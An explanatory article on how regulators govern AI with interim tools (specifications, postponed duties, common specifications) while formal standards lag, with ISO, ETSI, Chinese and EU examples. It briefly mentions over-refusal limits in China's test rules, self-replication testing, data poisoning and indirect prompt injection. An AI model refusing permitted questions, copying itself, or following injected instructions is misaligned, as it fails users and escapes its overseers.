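# Interim governance tools for AI capabilities that arrive before their standards

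## Why standards arrive late, and what counts as an interim tool

Interim governance tools are the rules, documents and permissions that regulators use until a formal standard or permanent rule is ready. Most come from older fields. Aviation authorities allowed particular companies to fly drones before general drone rules existed, drug regulators have approved gene therapies on incomplete evidence, and driverless taxi operators hold permits that expand in stages. Governments and companies now use similar tools for artificial intelligence, especially for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of their time.

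Technical standards arrive late because experts and national delegations usually need years to agree on them, while the abilities of frontier models change within months. Much of the slowness in reaching agreement is deliberate and follows from what a standard is.

### How a standard comes about

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the best-known publishers of international standards. They define a standard as a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, agreed by consensus among those who took part and approved by a recognised body. Roberts and Ziosi note in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that some scholars use the word more broadly, for any influential rule from an expert body, including an industry consortium. The narrower meaning, a formal standard, is the useful one for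 explaining delay, because the delay comes from reaching consensus.

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, each with one vote. The two organisations run a joint subcommittee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a project begins only when members propose it and other members approve, not on the organisations' own initiative. A working group of experts drafts the standard. Participating countries appoint these experts, but they act in a personal capacity. The joint rulebook, the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), divides the work into seven stages.

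| Stage | Document | Time under the Directives |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | Lapses after 24 months without a proposal |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12-week ballot, or 8 weeks if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Until the working group agrees |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks of comment on each draft |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12-week vote |
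| Approval | Final draft | 6-week vote |
| Publication | International Standard | Within 6 weeks |

A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and at least four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must promise experts. In the committee stage, countries comment on the text and the committee must respond to every comment. Drafts circulate until the chair judges that the members have reached consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and an opponent must be heard but cannot veto the draft. At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A country that votes no must give technical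 reasons, or its vote does not count.

The rounds of comment and voting add up to 38 weeks at their default lengths. A committee in a hurry can shorten the first ballot, skip the committee stage and, if nobody asks for technical changes after the enquiry vote, go straight to publication. That route takes about 26 weeks, not including time to write the text.

Real projects run much longer. ISO has offered its committees development tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, and an older ISO planning chart labels the two-year track "accelerated" and the three-year track the default. Under the 2026 Directives, the central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though a committee can obtain one extension of up to a year. The full wait is longer than these limits because the clock starts only once members have approved the proposal, according to an ISO planner,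 and excludes time that laboratories spend comparing test results. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, Chris Meserole says ISO/IEC's AI risk management standard took four to five years to develop, which he considers far too long. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that issues its own guidance, so he is not a neutral critic, but his estimate is plausible given the stages above. After publication, committees typically revise a standard every five years, although they may start sooner.

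The delay does have some benefit. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who credited the international bodies with strong reputations, robust procedures and wide representation. The experts also named the speed and complexity of AI among the bodies' main difficulties, and Roberts and Ziosi would leave the newest technical questions to other institutions. A small group of engineers could write a specification in weeks, but a country that had no part in it would have little reason to adopt it.

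### How laws rely on standards

Standards are voluntary on their own, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that few companies adopt the international AI standards. The simplest way for legislators to make a standard binding is to pass a law that names it and requires compliance, which also saves the government from writing the technical detail itself. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, though with broad exceptions.

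The European Union links laws to standards more loosely. A law states a requirement in general terms. The AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number or test. The European Commission then asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write a standard that supplies the missing detail. If the Commission accepts the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and it becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirement it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

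Under the presumption, a company that follows the harmonised standard does not have to prove separately that its product's accuracy is "appropriate", and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law. For a small firm, that difference can decide whether the product is worth selling.

When a standard is late, the law that relies on it still imposes a duty, but nobody can say with confidence how much accuracy, testing or documentation is enough. The AI Act is the current example, because CEN and CENELEC did not finish its standards on schedule. Many of the European documents derive from ISO/IEC ones, so a delay in the international committees can also delay the European documents.

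### The pace of AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the most widely cited measure of how fast their abilities grow, called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than the expert, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run unattended.

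In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that rate held for *m* months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6). In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. The table applies both rates to ISO's three tracks.

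| Length of the standards project | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5 | 32-fold | about 18-fold |
| 24 months | 6.7 | about 100-fold | about 48-fold |
| 36 months | 10 | about 1,000-fold | about 330-fold |

These calculations illustrate the pace of change. They are not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will continue, and small differences in the rate compound. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human task times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring, but a doubling time 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months would change the 36-month figure to about 550-fold or 2,200-fold, respectively. The time horizons of individual models are less certain, because a systematic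 error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Successive doublings of task length are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A thousandfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete therefore does not mean that the model is a thousand times more capable.

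In March 2025, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had found horizons of up to 27 hours, though the comparison is rough because they used a newer and harder set of tasks. A committee that opened an 18-month project in March 2025 would have published its standard in September 2026, for models that could handle far longer tasks than the models available when it began.

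METR's time-horizon figures do not measure danger. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check, and AI agents do worse on messier work. A model with a very long horizon in software might be harmless in most uses, while a model that competently answers one question about a pathogen could be dangerous after a few minutes. The figures are relevant to how long a test stays useful. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and by November it was using new ones. A formal standard that had fixed the old tasks as its test method would have needed revision almost at once.

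### Two older accounts of the difficulty

Technologies develop faster than the laws and institutions that oversee them. This mismatch is called the pacing problem, a phrase used as the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. In ITU's 2025 report, Lan Xue of Tsinghua University applies the phrase to AI and calls the problem probably the greatest challenge for practical governance. David Collingridge described a more awkward problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could change its course cheaply but knows too little about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users have built so much around the technology that change is slow and expensive.

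The two accounts lead to different advice. If pace were the only problem, faster committees would solve it. On Collingridge's account, a faster committee would write its rules with less knowledge and could entrench a mistake sooner. Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that remain easy to correct. An interim tool is an attempt at such a decision, since it lets a regulator act early, learn from what happens and replace the measure later. This works only to the extent that the activity itself can be reversed. A regulator can ground a drone, for example, but once a developer releases a model's parameters for anyone to download, as with open weights, nobody can recall them.

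### What makes a tool interim

An interim tool is a rule, document or permission meant to apply only until a formal standard or a permanent rule replaces it. Interim tools include measures as different as a voluntary code for AI companies and an emergency authorization for a vaccine, but we can compare them by asking the same five questions about each.

1. Who may act? The answer may be one named applicant, any company that meets certain criteria, or everybody.
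2. On what evidence? An applicant might have to submit a full trial, early laboratory results, a written safety plan or nothing at all.
3. Within what limits? A regulator can restrict the place, the number of users, the purpose or the scale.
4. With what duty to report? This covers what the holder must disclose, to whom and how soon after something goes wrong.
5. When does it end? The measure may stop on a fixed date under a sunset clause, or when the standard appears, or only when somebody decides to withdraw it.

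The fourth and fifth questions matter most for Collingridge's problem. A regulator that receives no reports knows no more at the end of the interim period than at its start, and if the stopgap has no set end, a rule based on thin evidence becomes permanent by default.

Some interim tools are documents that describe good practice, such as voluntary codes and technical specifications. A standards body can publish a technical specification with less consensus than a full standard needs. A single document can guide a whole industry, but companies can ignore it unless a law makes it binding. Other tools are permissions that let an activity go ahead, such as exemptions, emergency authorizations, conditional approvals and staged permits. A regulator can attach conditions to a permission and withdraw it, which gives the regulator more control over an individual company than a document does. But permissions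 work only where the activity is otherwise prohibited. Drug regulators can grant conditional approval because selling an unapproved drug is illegal. Where the law already allows a company to release a product without asking, the regulator has no permission to attach conditions to. Postponing a legal duty belongs to neither group because it changes only the date on which an existing rule begins to apply.

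Some other measures can look like interim tools. A moratorium forbids an activity for a time, and while it lasts, no applicant can gain an exemption by offering evidence or safeguards. An example would have been the six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for in March 2023. A permanent guideline, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out how organisations should act. It may be revised several times, but its publisher does not intend it to be replaced.

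The regulatory sandbox is the arrangement most similar to an interim tool. In a sandbox, companies test a product under a regulator's supervision while the regulator relaxes some of the usual rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a well-known early sandbox for financial services in 2016. A regulator running a sandbox can answer all five questions, since it chooses the participants, limits the number of customers, watches the results and sets a closing date. But a company leaves the sandbox when its test is over and comes under the ordinary rules, whether or not anyone has improved them. An interim tool instead governs the activity itself until a standard is ready to replace it. If the standard is late, the regulator has to decide whether to renew the tool or let it lapse.

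## Technical specifications published ahead of a standard

When a standards committee cannot reach the agreement a formal standard needs, or cannot wait for it, it may publish a less formal document and return to the subject later. ISO and IEC issue three kinds: the Technical Specification (TS), the Publicly Available Specification (PAS) and the International Workshop Agreement (IWA). All three are technical specifications in the general sense, but ISO and IEC use that name only for the TS. These documents are voluntary, unlike the common specifications that the European Commission may adopt when harmonised standards are missing.

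### Three lighter documents

A committee can choose a technical specification (TS) when the subject is still developing, or when a draft standard has failed its vote and the members want to save the work. A TS skips the 12-week enquiry vote and goes to a single eight-week ballot. As with a standard, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it, but a TS can pass even if more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

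A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is meant for urgent market needs. A committee can start one with a simple majority of the participating members who vote, and needs the same majority in an eight-week ballot to publish it. The committee may also take over a document that an outside organisation has already published, in which case the chair alone can open the ballot.

An International Workshop Agreement (IWA) is written outside the standards committees. ISO's or IEC's management board approves a proposed workshop, and the organisers announce it at least 90 days ahead. Any organisation may register without being appointed by its country, but participants must come from more than one country. The chair decides when the participants have reached consensus, and the text is then published without a further vote unless somebody appeals.

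| Document | Who approves it | Vote needed | Longest lifetime | What must then happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS | Participating members of the committee | Two-thirds of those voting | No limit | The committee reviews it within five years and confirms, revises or withdraws it |
| PAS | Participating members of the committee | Simple majority of those voting | Six years | Conversion into another document, or automatic withdrawal |
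| IWA | Registered workshop participants | None; the chair finds consensus | Six years | Review after three years; conversion or automatic withdrawal by the sixth |

These rules come from the current Directives, which took effect on 5 October 2026. According to a circular from ISO (2026), the new timetable for reviewing published documents applies only from 1 May 2027. The Directives also removed the option of turning a failed draft standard into a PAS.

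The main difference between the documents is that a PAS or an IWA expires automatically, while a committee can confirm a TS repeatedly, for up to 12 years each time. Turning a TS into a standard takes a new two-thirds vote and then the full enquiry and approval stages, so a committee that has lost interest can leave the provisional text in place indefinitely. The six-year limit on a PAS or an IWA is also a long time for frontier AI. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR measured, the time horizon would double 20 times in that period. A committee can set an earlier expiry date for a PAS, and would need to if the document fixed a test of model capabilities.

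A technical specification (TS) or publicly available specification (PAS) saves a few months of voting compared with a standard. At the default lengths, a standard needs 38 weeks of comment and voting. A TS needs about 20 if it begins with an ordinary proposal ballot, and a PAS needs as few as eight once the committee has decided to start. Both may save more time in drafting, because the experts do not have to satisfy as many objectors. But a document that half the committee opposed may have little influence, and ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject.

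### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers have a standard, ISO 26262, for hazards caused by faults, such as a failed sensor or a software error. A driver-assistance system can also be dangerous when everything works as designed. Its camera may not recognise a pedestrian in low sun, or the driver may stop watching the road because the car seems to steer itself. Engineers call the absence of unreasonable risk from such causes the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. AI models can similarly behave harmfully when no component has failed.

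On 10 January 2019 ISO published ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles* (2019), a publicly available specification (PAS) with guidance on designing and testing driver-assistance and automated driving systems before sale. It was written mainly for emergency braking and for levels 1 and 2 of driving automation, at which a human driver supervises the car throughout. Engineers could consider using it for higher levels, though ISO warned that "additional measures might be necessary". On 30 June 2022 ISO withdrew the PAS and replaced it with a full standard, ISO 21448.

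The text changed a great deal between the PAS and the standard, growing from a little over 50 pages to 181. The foreword to the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), lists a scope extended to every level of driving automation, revised definitions and a new clause on the period after customers begin to use the function. Where the PAS told engineers to look for "triggering events", the standard refers to triggering conditions, such as unusual light, and explains how they combine with a weakness in the system's specification or performance to produce hazardous behaviour. It also covers remote operators whose actions could create a hazard.

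Makers of driver-assistance systems had guidance nearly 42 months before the standard. The PAS offered much less to companies building driverless cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, when the only edition of the PAS was written for supervised cars. The PAS also had no clause on monitoring vehicles in use, although road experience is what manufacturers most lack when a technology is new.

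ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025, and a February 2026 ISO list of new work includes a proposed PAS on definitions and concepts for AI safety in road vehicles.

### From a British code to a European Standard

On 31 January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and information technology, based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code and completed it on 15 April 2025. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from its design to its disposal, and ETSI (2025) counts 72 narrower items under them. The threats it addresses include data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model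 will read.

ETSI then turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223. It submitted a draft for public enquiry and vote in September 2025 and adopted the final text on 8 December, just under eight months after completing the specification. ETSI attributes the standard's greater authority to the vote by national standards organisations. Those organisations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards.

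The headings of all 13 principles are the same in both documents. The most important visible change is in the references. The specification listed 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying it, among them OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* and security guidance from Google, Amazon and Cisco. Read literally, this list meant that a company needed its competitors' internal policies to apply the specification. In the standard, ETSI moved all 21 to a list of background reading not required for conformance. This change probably justified an extra round of review, because the earlier list would have caused trouble in any contract or law that cited the specification.

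The conversion was fast partly because the principles are general. Principle 9, for example, calls for "appropriate testing and evaluation". Guidance on how to check whether a system meets the provisions stayed in a separate technical specification, TS 104 216, which is less formal than a standard. Being a European Standard also does not by itself make the converted document a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

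### China's specification for generative AI

China had a binding rule before it had a technical document. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other agencies, took effect on 15 August 2023. Under the Measures, a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The Measures did not specify how many questions to put to a model or how many wrong answers were acceptable.

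On 29 February 2024, TC260, a national committee for cybersecurity standards, published numerical requirements in a technical document called TC260-003. It told companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and to have at least 90% of sampled answers pass. A model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a model could meet the 95% requirement by refusing every question.

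TC260-003, a committee's technical document, was followed by a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The standard was issued on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The letter T marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but companies that must submit an assessment to the regulator still have a strong reason to follow it. They had the same reason to follow TC260-003, which told them what to assess before filing. The Interim Measures, which TC260-003 supported, contain no expiry date and had not been replaced by a permanent rule when the standard was issued.

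### How much time the specifications bought

| Subject | Early document | Formal standard | Months until the standard | Months until it took full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving hazards without a fault | ISO/PAS 21448, 10 January 2019 | ISO 21448, 30 June 2022 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Cyber security of AI | TS 104 223, 15 April 2025 | EN 304 223, 8 December 2025 | 7.8 | 17.5 |
| Generative AI services in China | TC260-003, 29 February 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025, 25 April 2025 | 13.9 | 20.1 |

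For the European document, full effect means the deadline for national adoption. The figures are lead times, and the true gain may be larger or smaller. Without the PAS, the road-vehicle committee might have finished its standard sooner because its experts would have had only one text to write, or later because they would have had no experience with a first version.

The intervals also suggest that standardisation is faster when the content is stable. ETSI took less than eight months for general security principles that hardly changed, while ISO took three and a half years for a subject in which the technology outgrew the scope of the first document. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but the contrast fits Roberts and Ziosi's argument about the division of labour between standards bodies and newer institutions.

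### Who should write the technical detail

Roberts and Ziosi distinguish well-established "trailing-edge" issues, such as how a company should organise its risk management, from "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the newest model for a particular ability, where methods are still changing. They propose that ISO, IEC and similar bodies concentrate on standards for processes and management, and that AI institutes and industry consortia write the detailed specifications beneath them. A shipping container standard, they note, gives a manufacturer enough detail on dimensions and performance to build and test a container, but a standard on evaluating advanced AI models still leaves the developer to find the actual tests.

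Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. First, new organisations could replace the traditional bodies, as happened with the internet when engineers preferred the Internet Engineering Task Force to ISO. Roberts and Ziosi reply that internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect. AI safety standards mainly protect other people, so companies have less reason to write strict ones unless somebody presses them, and governments already rely on the traditional bodies for that purpose. Second, the traditional bodies could make more use of publicly available specifications and other fast procedures. Roberts and Ziosi think this would weaken the consensus that gives the bodies their authority and would still be slower than a consortium. A technical specification on treating unwanted bias supports their doubts about speed. ISO and IEC published it in 2024, well after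 chatbots had reached the mass market, and it does not focus on language models.

Roberts and Ziosi's proposal could be criticized for inviting capture, in which companies come to control the rules that apply to them. They warn that fast procedures invite capture because fewer people examine the text, and a consortium of AI developers is more exposed to it than an ISO committee. They address this partly by having the consortium work out the details of a standard that a broader body had already agreed. Companies also influence the traditional committees. Interviewees described large technology companies placing experts in several national delegations, and one contrasted people paid to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Roberts and Ziosi recommend grants and better training for under-represented groups.

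This answers only part of the objection. If the standard requires appropriate testing and the consortium defines what is appropriate, the consortium in effect decides which models pass. A government that relied on such a specification would need its own experts to judge whether the tests were hard enough.

Wider participation would improve scrutiny but slow the process. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, and a fast project could be over by then. Others reported that new members reopened questions a committee had nearly agreed on. Roberts and Ziosi would accept the delay for trailing-edge standards, which should last longer, but not for technical details that will soon change.

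A third complaint is that there is already too much overlapping guidance, which overwhelmed interviewees and lets a company choose the least demanding version. Roberts and Ziosi want standards bodies to build stronger relationships with the newer institutions and use them as informal intermediaries to fill in the technical detail of the broader standards. In 2025, MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, had official liaisons with the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but the government AI institutes had only weak ties to it. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from standards work.

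The evidence is limited because an ISO research grant funded the study and the interviews centred on fairness in language models, where countries disagree about values as well as methods. One participant pointed out that a US rule of thumb for detecting hiring discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain. Countries may agree more easily on how to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but such tests go out of date faster, and publishing them in full could help developers train a model to pass them.

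### Drafts and tests from outside the committees

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to speed up the start of the standards process with "zero drafts". NIST gathers public comments widely, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The first topics included documentation of models and datasets, and testing and evaluation of AI systems. A zero draft can shorten the writing and include people who could not attend years of meetings, but the committee must still hold every vote. Some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that commenting on a draft does not replace a seat on the committee.

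AI institutes and consortia supply more of the missing detail. Britain's AI Security Institute has published RepliBench, which tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself without human help, and guidance on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The Frontier Model Forum has issued technical reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities and on what a company's safety framework should contain. MLCommons publishes benchmarks for performance and safety. Companies can use these publications immediately, and Roberts and Ziosi found that such guidance often works like a standard in practice. As of mid-2025, however, neither this guidance nor any of NIST's zero drafts had become a formal international standard.

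The 2026 Directives replace two older fast procedures with the adoption process, a more direct route for such documents. A participating country or a recognised consortium can propose an existing document if its publisher consents. Members vote for four weeks on whether to proceed and for 12 weeks on the text, under the same approval rules as for any draft standard. Countries can reject a consortium's test but cannot rewrite it through this process. If their comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, unless the proposer has agreed to send the document through the ordinary procedure.

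No document could have completed the new process by early December 2026, because the two votes take at least 16 weeks and the rules had been in force for less than nine. An organisation that maintains its own document must repeat the process for each revision, so later versions would face the same delay. Sixteen weeks is slightly longer than the doubling time METR found for AI time horizons.

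## Postponed duties and official fallback rules

When a legal duty is due to start before the standard that explains it exists, the simplest response is for legislators to postpone the duty or for a regulator to announce that it will not penalise anyone for a time. Of the five questions that apply to interim tools, a postponement settles only the last, which is when the measure ends. Companies need not submit evidence, accept limits or report anything in the meantime unless legislators add those conditions separately. The European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties in 2026, although the Act already let the Commission write substitute rules.

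### How the AI Act's standards fell behind

The late standards concern high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mostly by purpose. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices, that may use AI as a safety component.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date too.

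The Commission's request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Where possible, the Commission wanted test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", not only general principles. The committee also could not always adapt international standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the ISO/IEC standard on AI management systems has different goals and definitions from the quality management system that the Act requires, so the committee had to write a new standard.

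In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then pass them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft would still go through a public enquiry, but if the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows and deal with any comments in the next version. They could publish a standard with a flaw that somebody had already pointed out. ISO has stricter rules for skipping the final vote.

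Several members of the joint technical committee protested that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, so the measures reduced debate on the subjects where the committee was finding it hardest to agree.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the standards. The European Commission replied that seven of its officials observed the committee and that it would review every finished standard, but that it had no power to interfere in the technical content. It had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission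 to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

By then the committee had finished EN 18286, the requested standard on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's citation of it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers how a company controls and documents its AI systems over their life. It does not set how accurate a particular system must be.

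The other requested standards were still in development in October 2026. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to public enquiry in May. The cybersecurity draft did so on 7 May, more than eight months after its due date, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the standards available by the end of 2026, but CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, summarising a report by the news outlet Euractiv, gives April 2027 for several of them. The Commission's request, as issued, expires on 28 February 2027.

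### New dates for the high-risk duties

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The duties would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 even if standards were not ready. For Annex I systems, the period would be 12 months and the final date 2 August 2028.

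Legislators kept those two final dates but dropped the link, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved Annex III duties from August 2026 to December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and Annex I duties from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation therefore set the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

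Fixed dates let companies plan, which is why Ireland preferred them in the comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They also remove an incentive to draft the standards slowly. Companies that would bear the duties have experts on the drafting committee, and under the Commission's proposal slow drafting could have postponed those duties, up to the final dates. The disadvantage is that fixed dates do not adjust to the standards' progress, so the duties could start before the standards are ready or later than necessary.

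The regulation postponing the duties appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, only six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems. For the eight months after the proposal, careful companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably move.

The delay will also last longer than 16 months for some products. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could remain outside the new rules for years. The original Act made an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Frequent updates may bring many other systems under the rules sooner, but companies will have a reason to describe their updates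 as minor.

### The Commission's power to write the rules itself

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications where standards are missing. *Article 41 Common Specifications* sets out the five-step procedure.

1. The Commission must first have asked one or more European standards bodies for a harmonised standard.
2. The request must have failed in at least one of four ways. No body accepted it, the standards did not arrive by the deadline, they did not deal sufficiently with fundamental rights, or they did not comply with the request.
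3. The Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect one "within a reasonable period".
4. Before it prepares a draft, the Commission must tell the committee of national representatives on standards that it considers these conditions met. While drafting, it must consult the Act's advisory forum.
5. The Commission adopts the specifications as an implementing act, after a committee of member states has voted on the text.

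A company that follows common specifications gains the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. If it chooses another method, it must justify that method and show that the result is at least equivalent. Common specifications are therefore binding in the sense that any alternative technical solution must reach the level they set.

Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, it must repeal any common specifications, or parts of them, that cover the same requirements. Otherwise two documents could give the same legal protection on different terms. This resembles a sunset clause triggered by an event instead of a date, so the specifications would remain in force if no acceptable standard ever arrived.

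The 2026 regulation did not change any of this. The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include none to Article 41. But the change to Article 40 gives the standards bodies more work, because it requires the Commission to request further documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety laws together. These documents are to build on the harmonised standards, most of which do not yet exist.

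By missing their deadline, CEN and CENELEC satisfied the second condition for nearly all the requested standards. The third is harder to meet, because the Act does not define a reasonable period and the committee is still producing drafts. Parliament and the Council listed common specifications among the late tools when they explained the postponement.

Article 41 covers the duties of developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models. The procedure begins with a request for standards, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not made one for these models. It therefore could not adopt common specifications for them, even if the need was urgent, and relied on a voluntary code of practice.

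According to CADE, the Commission planned to issue non-binding guidelines for high-risk systems if the standards were still missing when the duties began. The guidelines would explain what the Commission expects.

| Document | Who writes it | Benefit to a company that follows it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | Presumption of conformity | Revision, or withdrawal of the citation |
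| Common specifications | The Commission | Presumption of conformity | Repeal once the Commission cites a standard |
| Fallback guidelines | The Commission | An indication of what the Commission expects | Planned only as a transitional measure |

The Commission could publish guidelines faster and correct them more easily. But guidelines carry no presumption of conformity, so they would help small firms least.

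### Two delays for drones

The EU had already postponed a duty for lack of standards, in that case the requirement for new drones to carry class marks. The marks, from C0 to C4 for low-risk flights, show which technical requirements a drone meets and so how close to people it may fly. Under rules adopted in 2019, new drones sold for such flights would have needed a mark from July 2022. The Commission first moved the date to 1 January 2023 because of the pandemic. In March 2022 it adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/425, which added another year because the standards manufacturers needed were late.

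Owners could fly unmarked drones during the delay, but a drone weighing between 500 grams and 2 kilograms had to stay at least 50 metres from people. A marked C2 drone could fly as close as 30 metres, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode. The manufacturer DJI obtained the first C1 certificate in August 2022, after an independent body examined its drone. The transition ended on 1 January 2024 as planned. People could keep flying unmarked drones bought before then, but those weighing 250 grams or more had to stay well away from people and built-up areas.

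In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left the legal dates unchanged but relaxed enforcement. Its Remote ID rule of January 2021 requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location. Manufacturers had to comply by 16 September 2022, using a test method the FAA had accepted. The FAA accepted the first such method, based on an industry standard, on 11 August, five weeks before the deadline. It then said it would exercise discretion in enforcing the rule against manufacturers until 16 December.

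Pilots had to comply by 16 September 2023, a year after manufacturers. By then the add-on modules that let an older drone broadcast were scarce and expensive, and the FAA had not yet approved many of the sites where pilots could fly without Remote ID. The FAA announced that it would take these difficulties into account when enforcing the rule until 16 March 2024. After that, pilots who did not comply risked fines or the loss of their certificates.

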